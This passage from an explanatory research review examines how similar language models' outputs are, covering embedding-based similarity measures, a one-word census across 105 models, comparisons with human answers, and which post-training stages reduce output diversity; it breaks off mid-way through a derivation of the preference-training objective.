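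They then reworded the metaphor prompt in five ways meant to produce more varied answers, and tested each version on all twelve topics and 15 models. In one version, they asked the model to avoid clichés. In another, they asked it to think of what most language models would write and then do something else. In the most effective version, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

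With the poet prompt, the average distance between answers in the whole pool (one minus cosine similarity) rose from 0.34 to 0.44. The effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the answers varied in, rose from 44 to 120. The poet prompt also made answers about a quarter shorter, so longer answers don't explain the increase. Across three measures of variety, each applied within models, between models and to the whole pool, every new version scored higher than the original wording in at least 79.6% of comparisons.

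The effect on ideas is less clear. The share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 39% to 18% under the poet prompt. But the share that Claude couldn't assign to any common idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which by itself lowers the first figure. Among the answers it could assign, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

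Each model's own answers became more spread out, but the models' average answers hardly moved apart. By the cosine measure, four of the five new versions brought these averages slightly closer together. An owner who adds a line about startling imagery can therefore expect a less repetitive agent, but if every owner adds the same line, agents on different models may still tend towards the same kinds of answer.

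Jiang and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation between answers. They also say they haven't established what causes the similarity, and they plan to test changes to training and other ways of drawing tokens.

### Similar meaning, different form

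So far, a single score has measured how similar two answers are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, split similarity into 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. They also asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, similarity of form.

Embedding similarity matched the ratings of similarity in meaning only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.417 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For similarity in form, the correlation was 0.140, too weak to distinguish from chance. Comparing answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation for meaning to 0.606. In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave them 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

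The researchers then compared answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from one model, between answers from different models, and between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. They combined the three into a single figure:

N = (random distance − between-model distance) ÷ (random distance − within-model distance)

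An N of 1 means two different models are as close to each other as one model is to itself, and an N of 0 means they are no closer than random pairs.

| What the measure compares | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
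| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of closing line | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. Two agents on different models may well recommend the same action, but one will use headings and end with an offer of more help while the other does neither. Two agents on the same model tend to share these habits as well as the recommendation. Form is therefore a better clue than meaning to whether two agents share a model, at least when neither has instructions about how to write.

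The random pairs behind the figure of 0.905 for meaning mostly answer different prompts, as in the original Hivemind baseline, so almost any two relevant answers to the same prompt would look close by comparison. The figure therefore does not mean that models share 90% of their ideas. Without the random pairs, the same row of the table shows that answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from one model. The researchers use N only to rank the measures.

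They also looked for a trend, using one model a year from each of five open-weight families between 2024 and 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that clearly changed, but different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 that changed. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings and rose by 9.6% when measured sentence by sentence, so embeddings alone would have suggested that models were becoming more alike. The models varied in size and design from year to year, and most were small, so the trend may not hold for the largest commercial models. If it does, agents that share a model will become more alike, and replacing some of them with another model will add more variety than it used to.

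### Comparison with human writing

Another way round the problems of embeddings is to pick one feature of a text and compare its spread in human and model writing. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, used the writing that models probably learned from. They define generative monoculture as a narrower spread of some feature in a model's output than in the human-written source data for the same task:

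Dispersion(feature in model output) < Dispersion(feature in source data)

The feature could be how positive a review is or which algorithm a program uses, and dispersion could be any standard measure of spread.

One test used 742 books, with ten reviews of each from the website Goodreads. Several models wrote up to ten reviews of each book, and a classifier judged whether each review was positive. Only 2.8% of the books had an average score above 0.95 from human reviewers, where 1 means that every review was positive. The figure was 82.1% for Llama-2-chat, a model from Meta, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It was only 5.9% for Llama-2's base model, close to the human figure, which suggests that post-training contributes to the difference.

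Telling the models to write as particular people helped Llama-2-chat, whose figure fell to 58.1%, but the figures for the two OpenAI models stayed above 97%. Raising the temperature helped a little before the text began to lose coherence. At a temperature of 1.5 with no top-p limit, only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were coherent enough to use.

A second test used 100 easy programming problems and compared only correct solutions. The human solutions to each problem were so different that a program for detecting copied code found no overlap. The models' solutions overlapped heavily and used a narrower range of algorithms. But the models were correct more than twice as often as the human programmers, and their code ran faster. A tool that avoids bad answers should lose some variety, but many programs written by one model could share a security flaw.

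These comparisons have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues could only guess that the Goodreads reviews were in the training data, and the models they tested are now old. They also compared one model with many people, and a single person who reviewed the same book ten times would probably be repetitive too. That comparison is still the relevant one for agents, because if ten agents running on one model replace ten human reviewers, readers get the variety of one model instead of ten people.

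In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) apply the same idea to proposals for dealing with climate change and ask which ones become more or less common. They use base models as the reference rather than human writing, because the mix of opinions in any collection of human writing depends on who wrote it and for whom. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it can't detect narrowing that happened before post-training.

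### How much repetition is left?

The stricter baseline also allows a rough estimate of how often one model repeats an idea. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs from one model. If every pair with the same idea scored above 0.8, between 43% and 52% of the model's pairs would have to share an idea to reach that total, and more would have to if some of those pairs scored lower. This estimate assumes that the figures for different ideas, which come from a mixed pool of models, also hold within a single model. The true share could be lower if a model's own style makes its answers more alike whatever they say.

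The evidence that different models share ideas is weaker. Their similarity ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end almost exactly matches the similarity of pairs with different ideas, so two models there may have little in common beyond the prompt. Models at the high end probably do share ideas. The labelled metaphors confirm this for some topics without relying on embeddings, since a river appears in 80% to 90% of answers from dozens of models.

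Researchers studying agents in the wild therefore can't conclude much from a high similarity score alone. Two agents replying to the same post could score above 0.8 even if they make different points, use different models and haven't read each other's replies. Prompts that ask for a single word avoid this problem because researchers can count exact matches and ask people the same question.

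## How often do different models choose the same word, and how do people compare?

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 short requests to 105 language models from more than twenty laboratories. Ninety-five of the requests had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other was "Pick a word." Nearly every model answered each request eight times, in separate conversations, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. Parikh merged plurals and variant spellings, then counted identical words among the 78,348 usable answers.

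Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. Rose made up 92% for flowers, as did carrot for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. The most common answer's share was 58% in the median category and lowest for virtues, where honesty led with 23%.

The models often gave the same answer even when they could choose any word. When asked to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%), while the next most common word, "apple", came up 44 times. Two of these answers drawn at random match about 22% of the time, compared with about 90% for two answers about trees.

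### Why count exact matches?

Exact matching avoids Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to embedding scores, because oak and maple count as different answers however close their embeddings are. In a pilot, Parikh tried an embedding measure on longer answers, and Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, was the most unusual model, because of the length and formatting of its answers. When limited to one word, it was more conventional than most of the other models.

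The one-word rule might produce agreement, so Parikh ran the questions without it and recorded the first definite answer in each reply. Oak still made up 95% of answers to its question, while rose fell from 93% to 85%. The rule mattered more for people's names. Picasso was the most common painter named under the rule, with 59% of answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when models could use more than one word.

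### Do models just choose common words?

Models do not seem to be simply repeating the words that appear most often in the text they learned from. Parikh compared the answers with word counts from several large collections of English text. The models' favourite was also the most common of the words they gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" but accounted for just 4 of 828 vegetable answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. On average, the favourites took 63% of the answers, compared with the 12% expected if models had chosen among these same answers in proportion to word frequency.

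Frequency has some influence, since the more common words in a category tended to get more answers (average rank correlation of 0.30). The test also measures only how common a word is overall. Writers could still use "oak" most often as an example of a tree, and models could have learned the habit from them.

### Scoring each model

To compare models, Parikh used a score called answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely a model's answers are, judging by everyone else's. The score for a single answer is:

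s = −log₂[(times other models gave the answer + 1) ÷ (number of other models' answers + number of different answers)]

Suppose the other models gave 123 answers: cheddar 111 times, gouda 7 times, brie 3 times and feta twice. The model being scored says cheddar four times, gouda three times and halloumi once. Together they named five different cheeses, so the denominator is 123 + 5 = 128.

- Cheddar scores −log₂(112/128), or 0.19 bits.
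- Gouda scores −log₂(8/128), or 4 bits.
- Halloumi scores −log₂(1/128), or 7 bits. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have an infinite score.

The average over the model's eight answers is 2.47 bits. Each extra bit means the other models are, on average, half as likely to give this model's answers.

Averaged over all categories, the scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Thirty-two percent of Phi-4's answers were unique to it, although some of these were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Mainstream assistants had the lowest scores, including Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1.13 and Grok 4.5 at 1.17. Models from the leading American laboratories averaged 1.54, and those from Chinese laboratories averaged 1.59. Six models that online communities had modified, or that developers had tuned to play characters, averaged 2.50.

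The favourite answer took 64% on average among the 87 models from major laboratories and 56% among the other 18, so the less conventional models did not create the consensus. Size, age and amount of post-training vary together in this collection, so the scores can't show which of them makes a model conventional.

A high score can come from a steady preference or from a more random draw. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, while most models said cheddar and apple. WizardLM-2, by contrast, scored 3.04 bits at the ordinary setting and only 0.94 at a temperature of 0, the lowest of any model. Its most likely answers were as conventional as anyone's, so an owner who chose it for variety would lose that variety by turning the temperature down. (This check didn't work for every model, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature request, including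 all those for Claude.)

Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer. For 25 models that let the user switch this off, the average score was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 bits with it. An agent that reasons before choosing may therefore be more likely to choose what the others choose.

Parikh tested three open models at each stage of training to see when the agreement appears. The models moved most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, which raised those answers' share from 23% to 54% in OLMo 3.1 32B. The base models already tended to rank these answers above the other leading ones, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

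### Are newer models more alike?

Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more conventional answers than earlier ones. GPT's score fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude's fell further, from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but has since risen unevenly. Opus 5 scored 1.67, Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, while Sonnet 5 scored 1.19 and Opus 5.5 scored 1.35.

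DeepSeek's models showed no consistent trend. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, twice as much as the earlier V3-0324, although both descend from the same base model. Later training can evidently make a model either more or less conventional.

Across all six families, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27. It shrank to −0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero, when Parikh analyzed small and large models separately. The decline was clearest in categories that already had a dominant answer, where the average score fell from 1.04 bits for each family's oldest model to 0.48 for its newest. In the most varied categories, it fell only from 2.90 to 2.51.

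Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found signs of broader convergence among 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked for unusual uses of everyday objects and measured the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the 100 Infinity-Chat queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt once, and the researchers embedded its whole list of uses as a single text, so changes in length or layout could explain part of the fall. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models did not become more alike overall between 2024 and 2026. The evidence for convergence is better for short questions with an obvious answer than for writing in general.

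### Second choices and family traces

Models that don't give the most common answer usually give the same alternative. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit in an earlier round, the number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Telling agents to avoid the obvious answer may therefore lead many of them to the same alternative.

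Rarer answers partly reflect a model's family. Parikh looked for pairs of models that shared more rare answers than expected from how often each avoided the favourite and how far down the list of answers it usually went. None of the 5,460 pairs passed this test, probably because two models share too few rare answers in 96 categories for the test to detect much. The pattern appeared when Parikh pooled the pairs by family. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar other model was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from those two habits alone.

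A model's rare answers are also consistent enough to identify it. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then used those frequencies to infer which model had most likely given a new set of answers. With one answer to each of 40 questions, this method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) likewise found recognisable patterns in the single-token answers of 165 models.

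A model can agree with the others on most questions and still be recognisable, because it tends to repeat the few answers on which it differs. A model that answers "petrichor", the scent of rain on dry ground, when most others answer "lavender" is likely to do so again. If two agents both give "petrichor", that is better evidence that they share a model than if both give a common answer like "lavender", which is almost no evidence, but it is still far from proof.

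### How varied are people's answers?

People also have favourite examples, which psychologists have recorded for decades by asking volunteers to list members of a category. Parikh compared the models with American students, using only the first item on each student's list from data that Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004. In 18 of the 20 categories that both sources covered, the most common answer made up a larger share of responses among the models than among the students.

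| Answer | Share of people | Share of model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 31% | 95% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
| United States, for a country | 66% | 0.2% |
| Most common answer, average of 20 categories | 36% | 69% |

The two exceptions were country and occupation. Two thirds of the students named the country they lived in, while the models divided their answers among Japan, France, Canada and others. For occupation, "doctor" was the most common answer in both groups, at about a third.

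Each student gave one first answer, while each model gave eight. To make the comparison fairer, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers, which gives rare answers less weight, was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. At least one person had also given 92% of the models' answers, but the models left out most of what people said.

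Exact wording can greatly change these figures. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt used the students' wording, "a precious stone". For the six categories where the wording differed, Parikh therefore used 44 models' answers to the students' version. The 20 shared categories also tend to have an obvious example, so the models' average of 69% is higher than it would be across all 96.

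American students are a narrow group, and a wider sample of people would probably vary more. Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) collected lists from 1,011 adults for *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* and compared them with British lists. The blue tit was the second most common bird on the British lists but didn't appear in the Australian norms. People name what they see around them, so mixing people from different places adds variety.

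Running one model many times produces less varied word choices than asking many people. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared models with people on 490 cue words. For each cue, 100 people had written down the first word that came to mind, giving 38.4 different answers on average. A hundred runs per cue at a temperature of 1 produced an average of 14.5 different answers from Mistral 7B, 6.8 from Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4 from Qwen 2.5 32B. For "beach", 47% of the people and all 100 Qwen runs answered "sand".

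Raising the temperature to 2 increased Mistral's figure to 33.8, close to the human figure, but also made its answers less typical of what people say. Qwen's figure rose only to 2.6. None of the three models matched people's mixture of common and unusual answers at any setting.

### Original answers that resemble one another

A model can do well on a creativity test and still give much the same answers as other models. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three such tests to 22 models and 102 people. In one, participants list unusual uses for an object, such as a book. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and keep adding the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

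The study scored originality by embedding distance, for example between an object and its suggested uses. It measured variety as the distance between different participants' answers to the same test. The main comparison of variety used seven models from different companies, so that related models wouldn't exaggerate the similarity.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
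|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two tests and less original on the third, but the models' answers varied less than people's on all three. The published version of the study, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reached the same conclusion.

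Models can score well on originality and still show little variety as a group, because originality concerns one participant's answer and variety concerns everyone's answers together. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for a list of unrelated words. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, although 70% of its lists contained "microscope". The later GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. The test scores the distance between the words within a list, so a model can repeat one good list and score well every time. The more creative half of the people still scored higher on average than any model tested.

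Wenger and Kenett relied on embeddings, but unlike the original Hivemind study, they compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same prompts. To test whether the form of the answers explained the difference, they kept only one-word uses. The models' variety was then 0.708 and the people's was 0.850, a gap about half as wide as before. Form may explain some of the original difference, but the models' answers were still more alike than the people's.

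Using models from different companies added little variety. On a longer version of the unusual-uses test, five of Meta's Llama models scored 0.441 for variety, and the seven unrelated models scored 0.445. Adding a system prompt with instructions to give bold, novel answers and an offer of $200 for the highest score raised variety from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger says that commercial models are trained on the same data and for the same goal. That could explain the similarity, but these tests weren't designed to find its cause.

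### From one-word questions to agents

Deployed agents have much longer prompts than the models in the census, and they are seldom asked to name something like a tree. Their choices also have consequences, whereas neither the models nor the students had any reason to match or avoid others' answers. The census used only English, and it weighted every model equally, although a few popular models probably run most agents.

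Even a request without a system prompt may contain instructions that the sender can't see. Parikh found in billing records that the same one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. The extra text came from Grok's developer or from the service that passed on the requests. Hidden prompts could therefore account for some of the similarities and differences between models.

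Parikh also tried two very short system prompts on 14 models. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." lowered it by 9 to 16. With four answers to each of 31 questions, the method still identified the model more than 90% of the time. A one-line persona changes some of a model's answers but leaves most of its answering patterns intact. The accuracy figures don't show whether the changed answers were closer to or further from the common favourites, and a full persona file could have a much larger effect.

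## Where in training do the shared defaults come from?

Different models could acquire the same default answers from overlapping pretraining text, similar example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or raters with similar tastes in preference training. They could also acquire them from text written by another company's model, which can enter the training data at any stage.

Copies of one model share every parameter, so they will be alike whichever of these causes produced a habit. Comparing different models is more informative, because each cause would produce a different pattern of similarities among them.

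| Possible cause | Models from one developer | Models from different developers | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Alike | Alike, as far as their text overlaps | Base models already have the same favourites |
| Instruction examples | Alike if the developer reuses its examples | Alike only if the developers chose similar examples | Favourites appear or change during SFT |
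| Preference training | Alike if they share raters or a grading model | Each repeats itself more, but they agree more only if they began with the same favourites or the raters push them the same way | Variety falls after SFT |
| Another model's output | Alike if they learned from the same teacher | A model resembles its teacher, whichever company built it | Rare habits pass from teacher to student |

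The causes can also combine. Pretraining might supply several likely answers, for example, and later stages might pick one and strengthen it.

### Similarity after each stage

Most companies release only finished models, so researchers who want to compare training stages depend on a few open families. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used two from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. Both go through SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

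The researchers gave each version the 100 open-ended queries from the Artificial Hivemind study, drew 50 answers to each and averaged the embedding similarity.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers have already converged after SFT, before any preference training. Queries that produced the most uniform answers after SFT also tended to do so at later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages. Parikh's census likewise found the largest shift towards common answers at SFT.

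The evidence that answers are already similar after SFT is weaker for Tülu than for OLMo. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and the smaller Tülu model's answers had a similarity of only 0.706 after SFT. DPO then reduced the average distance between answers (one minus the similarity) by about a third in both Tülu models, compared with 13% to 15% in the OLMo models. The experiment also left out base models, which can't reliably answer such queries, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity SFT added.

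### Bringing out a favourite metaphor

To find out what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues ran their own on the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 general examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image they expected for those topics. The model could therefore learn the format from these metaphors, but not which images to use for the test topics.

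After this training, the researchers asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. One image was clearly the most common for four of them: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. The answers about hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic made up 39% of the answers. With a second format, "Like [image], [topic] is", the most common images were similar, but the answers varied more.

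These favourites must have come mostly from pretraining, since nothing in the added examples pointed to them. But the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining. Claude wrote the 30 metaphors, so the model may have picked up a chatbot's literary style along with the format, and that style may go with certain images.

### Planting a metaphor

Next, the researchers tried to change the favourites. They trained four separate models, adding a single metaphor about each topic to the training set. For the first three models, they added the metaphor that had ranked first, second or sixth for that topic, respectively. For the fourth, they added a food metaphor that had never come up, such as a sandwich for time or a potluck for language.

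Planting an image in the training set raised its share of answers more if the image was already common. The top-ranked images rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, while the sixth-ranked ones reached only 1% to 12%. The foods never became common, even though the test prompt had the same wording as the planted example and training went through the whole set 14 times. The model trained on the sandwich still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

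Repeating the example changed this result. The model started using the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies, whereas one copy was enough for the river metaphor. This test by Fortier and colleagues shows that SFT can introduce an unlikely preference, but it takes more examples. Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong.

Five to seven copies are only about 0.5% to 0.7% of such a small training set, and commercial datasets may well contain more repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A pattern can therefore spread from instruction data, although the base model may already have been likely to produce this one.

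### Base models under different prompts

If the favourites come from pretraining, they should be present in base models. Fortier and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B before post-training, with three kinds of prompt. The plainest, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", produced varied and sometimes messy continuations. The second began with three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt, as a chatbot might.

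The last two prompts made the answers much more alike, and the chatbot opening had the strongest effect. It produced these favourites:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
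| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

A base model can be as repetitive as a chatbot, but only under some prompts. When the examples in the prompt were well-known metaphors, the model compared time to a river in 82% of its answers and to a thief in 17%. With less conventional examples, the share of river answers fell to 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 images.

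These results make sense if a base model has learned to continue many kinds of writing. A prompt that sounds like a chatbot, or like a list of clichés, makes the conventional kind more likely. SFT may have much the same effect permanently. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) supports this account with tests in which models made random choices. The base models' distributions of answers varied widely with the wording of the request. After SFT, the distributions for all wordings moved close to a single distribution that the base model could already produce under some prompt. Preference training then changed that distribution only slightly.

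However, the final model doesn't always keep the base model's favourite. Llama's base model preferred a bridge for language and a time machine for nostalgia, but after Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuning it preferred a map and a photograph. Pretraining seems to leave several strong candidates, and later training or the prompt helps determine which one the model favours.

### A habit that appears only after tuning

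Number choices provide evidence that post-training can also create a default. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number from 1 up to a limit, which ranged from 5 to 100, and calculated the probability of every possible number directly instead of collecting samples. For all 15 models with usable base and post-trained versions, the probabilities were less even after post-training. When choosing from 1 to 30, Google's Gemma 3 4B went from a nearly even spread to giving 17 practically every time.

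Excluding the top of the range, base models chose multiples of ten about as often as expected if every number were equally likely. Post-trained models almost never chose them. Ansari therefore argues that post-training makes models avoid round numbers. But the base models answered only one style of prompt, so a different style might have brought out the same tendency, as happened with the metaphors.

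Tuning made individual models much more predictable when picking a number, but it did not always make different models pick the same one. Most post-trained models chose 7 from the range 1 to 10. For higher ranges, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the model and prompt combinations.

### The case against preference training

Before these studies appeared, many researchers blamed preference training for the loss of variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models after SFT with models further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. They used an early Llama model with 7 billion parameters and sampled 16 answers to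 each of 500 inputs.

RLHF made the answers to each input substantially less varied than SFT alone did, but it also helped the models handle unfamiliar inputs. In the test on summarising Reddit posts, both the example summaries and the preferences came from people, so preference training can evidently reduce variety even when SFT hasn't used another model's writing. In the instruction-following test, the SFT examples came from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

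A post on the forum LessWrong, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argued that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to narrow a model's output more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) offers evidence that the shared defaults come from preference training, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those whose spelling overlapped enough. If all ten were in one group, the model had in effect given a single answer. The table compares two model families, Zephyr and Tülu 3.

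| Stage | Zephyr: questions with one group | Zephyr: average groups | Tülu 3: questions with one group | Tülu 3: average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

(Tülu's last row also includes its final reinforcement learning.)

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT doesn't, but this rests on Zephyr's increase from three questions to eight, which is weak evidence. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, which suggests that SFT and DPO contributed equally. Tülu's average even rose after SFT.

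### The training data can decide the stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that two versions of one model can lose variety at different stages of training. They followed several versions of OLMo 3 7B, all trained from the same base model, and measured the embedding distance between 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks.

The Think version, which reasons before answering, was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. A third group, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

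| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened at SFT, and DPO removed little more. Instruct's SFT started from a model with only 38% of the original variety and raised it to 62%. DPO then removed more than a third of the variety Instruct had after SFT.

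Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's output can be less or more varied than the data it is meant to match, depending on the model and dataset, and that further fine-tuning can correct both problems.

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety against relying on only one or two teacher models. Their comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers, though, because the two sets of examples also differed in content and format. Both versions ended with about a third of the original variety, so broader SFT data mostly delayed the loss.

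### Why the measures disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. In the clearest case, Tülu 3, DPO made answers to open-ended queries much more alike in Fortier and colleagues' embedding test but barely changed answers to TruthfulQA in Liu's spelling test. Both results can be true, because a model can repeat one idea for a metaphor while still wording factual answers in many ways.

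Measures of wording and meaning can even move in opposite directions. When writing stories, OLMo's Think version scored higher than the base model for varied wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54). Liu saw a similar gap in Qwen3-14B. On the full set of 790 questions, all ten answers fell into one group 40% of the time when compared by spelling and 79% of the time when compared by embeddings. The spelling figure also depended on answer length, falling from 32% to 8% in a smaller test when Liu allowed answers of 200 tokens instead of 40.

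The answer also depends on whether researchers measure randomness in each word or variety between whole answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. By Liu's measure, Zephyr kept 66% of its base model's word-by-word randomness after DPO, but a model can vary many small words without changing the point of its answer.

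Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from errors and is not worth keeping. Training that removes those errors will make the remaining answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by looking only at correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained, but on one coding test less than 10% did. RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

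Together, the studies suggest that more than one training stage contributes to the shared defaults. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often causes most of the loss in output diversity, especially when its examples come from few sources, and preference training can remove much of the diversity that remains.

### How preference training sharpens a distribution

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when it works exactly as intended. The developer wants answers with high rewards, but also adds a penalty if the model drifts too far from an earlier version, called the reference. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the reference's probability of answer y, q(y) the new model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise:

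Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) ÷ p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures drift, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises it. To find the best q, define a new distribution:

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

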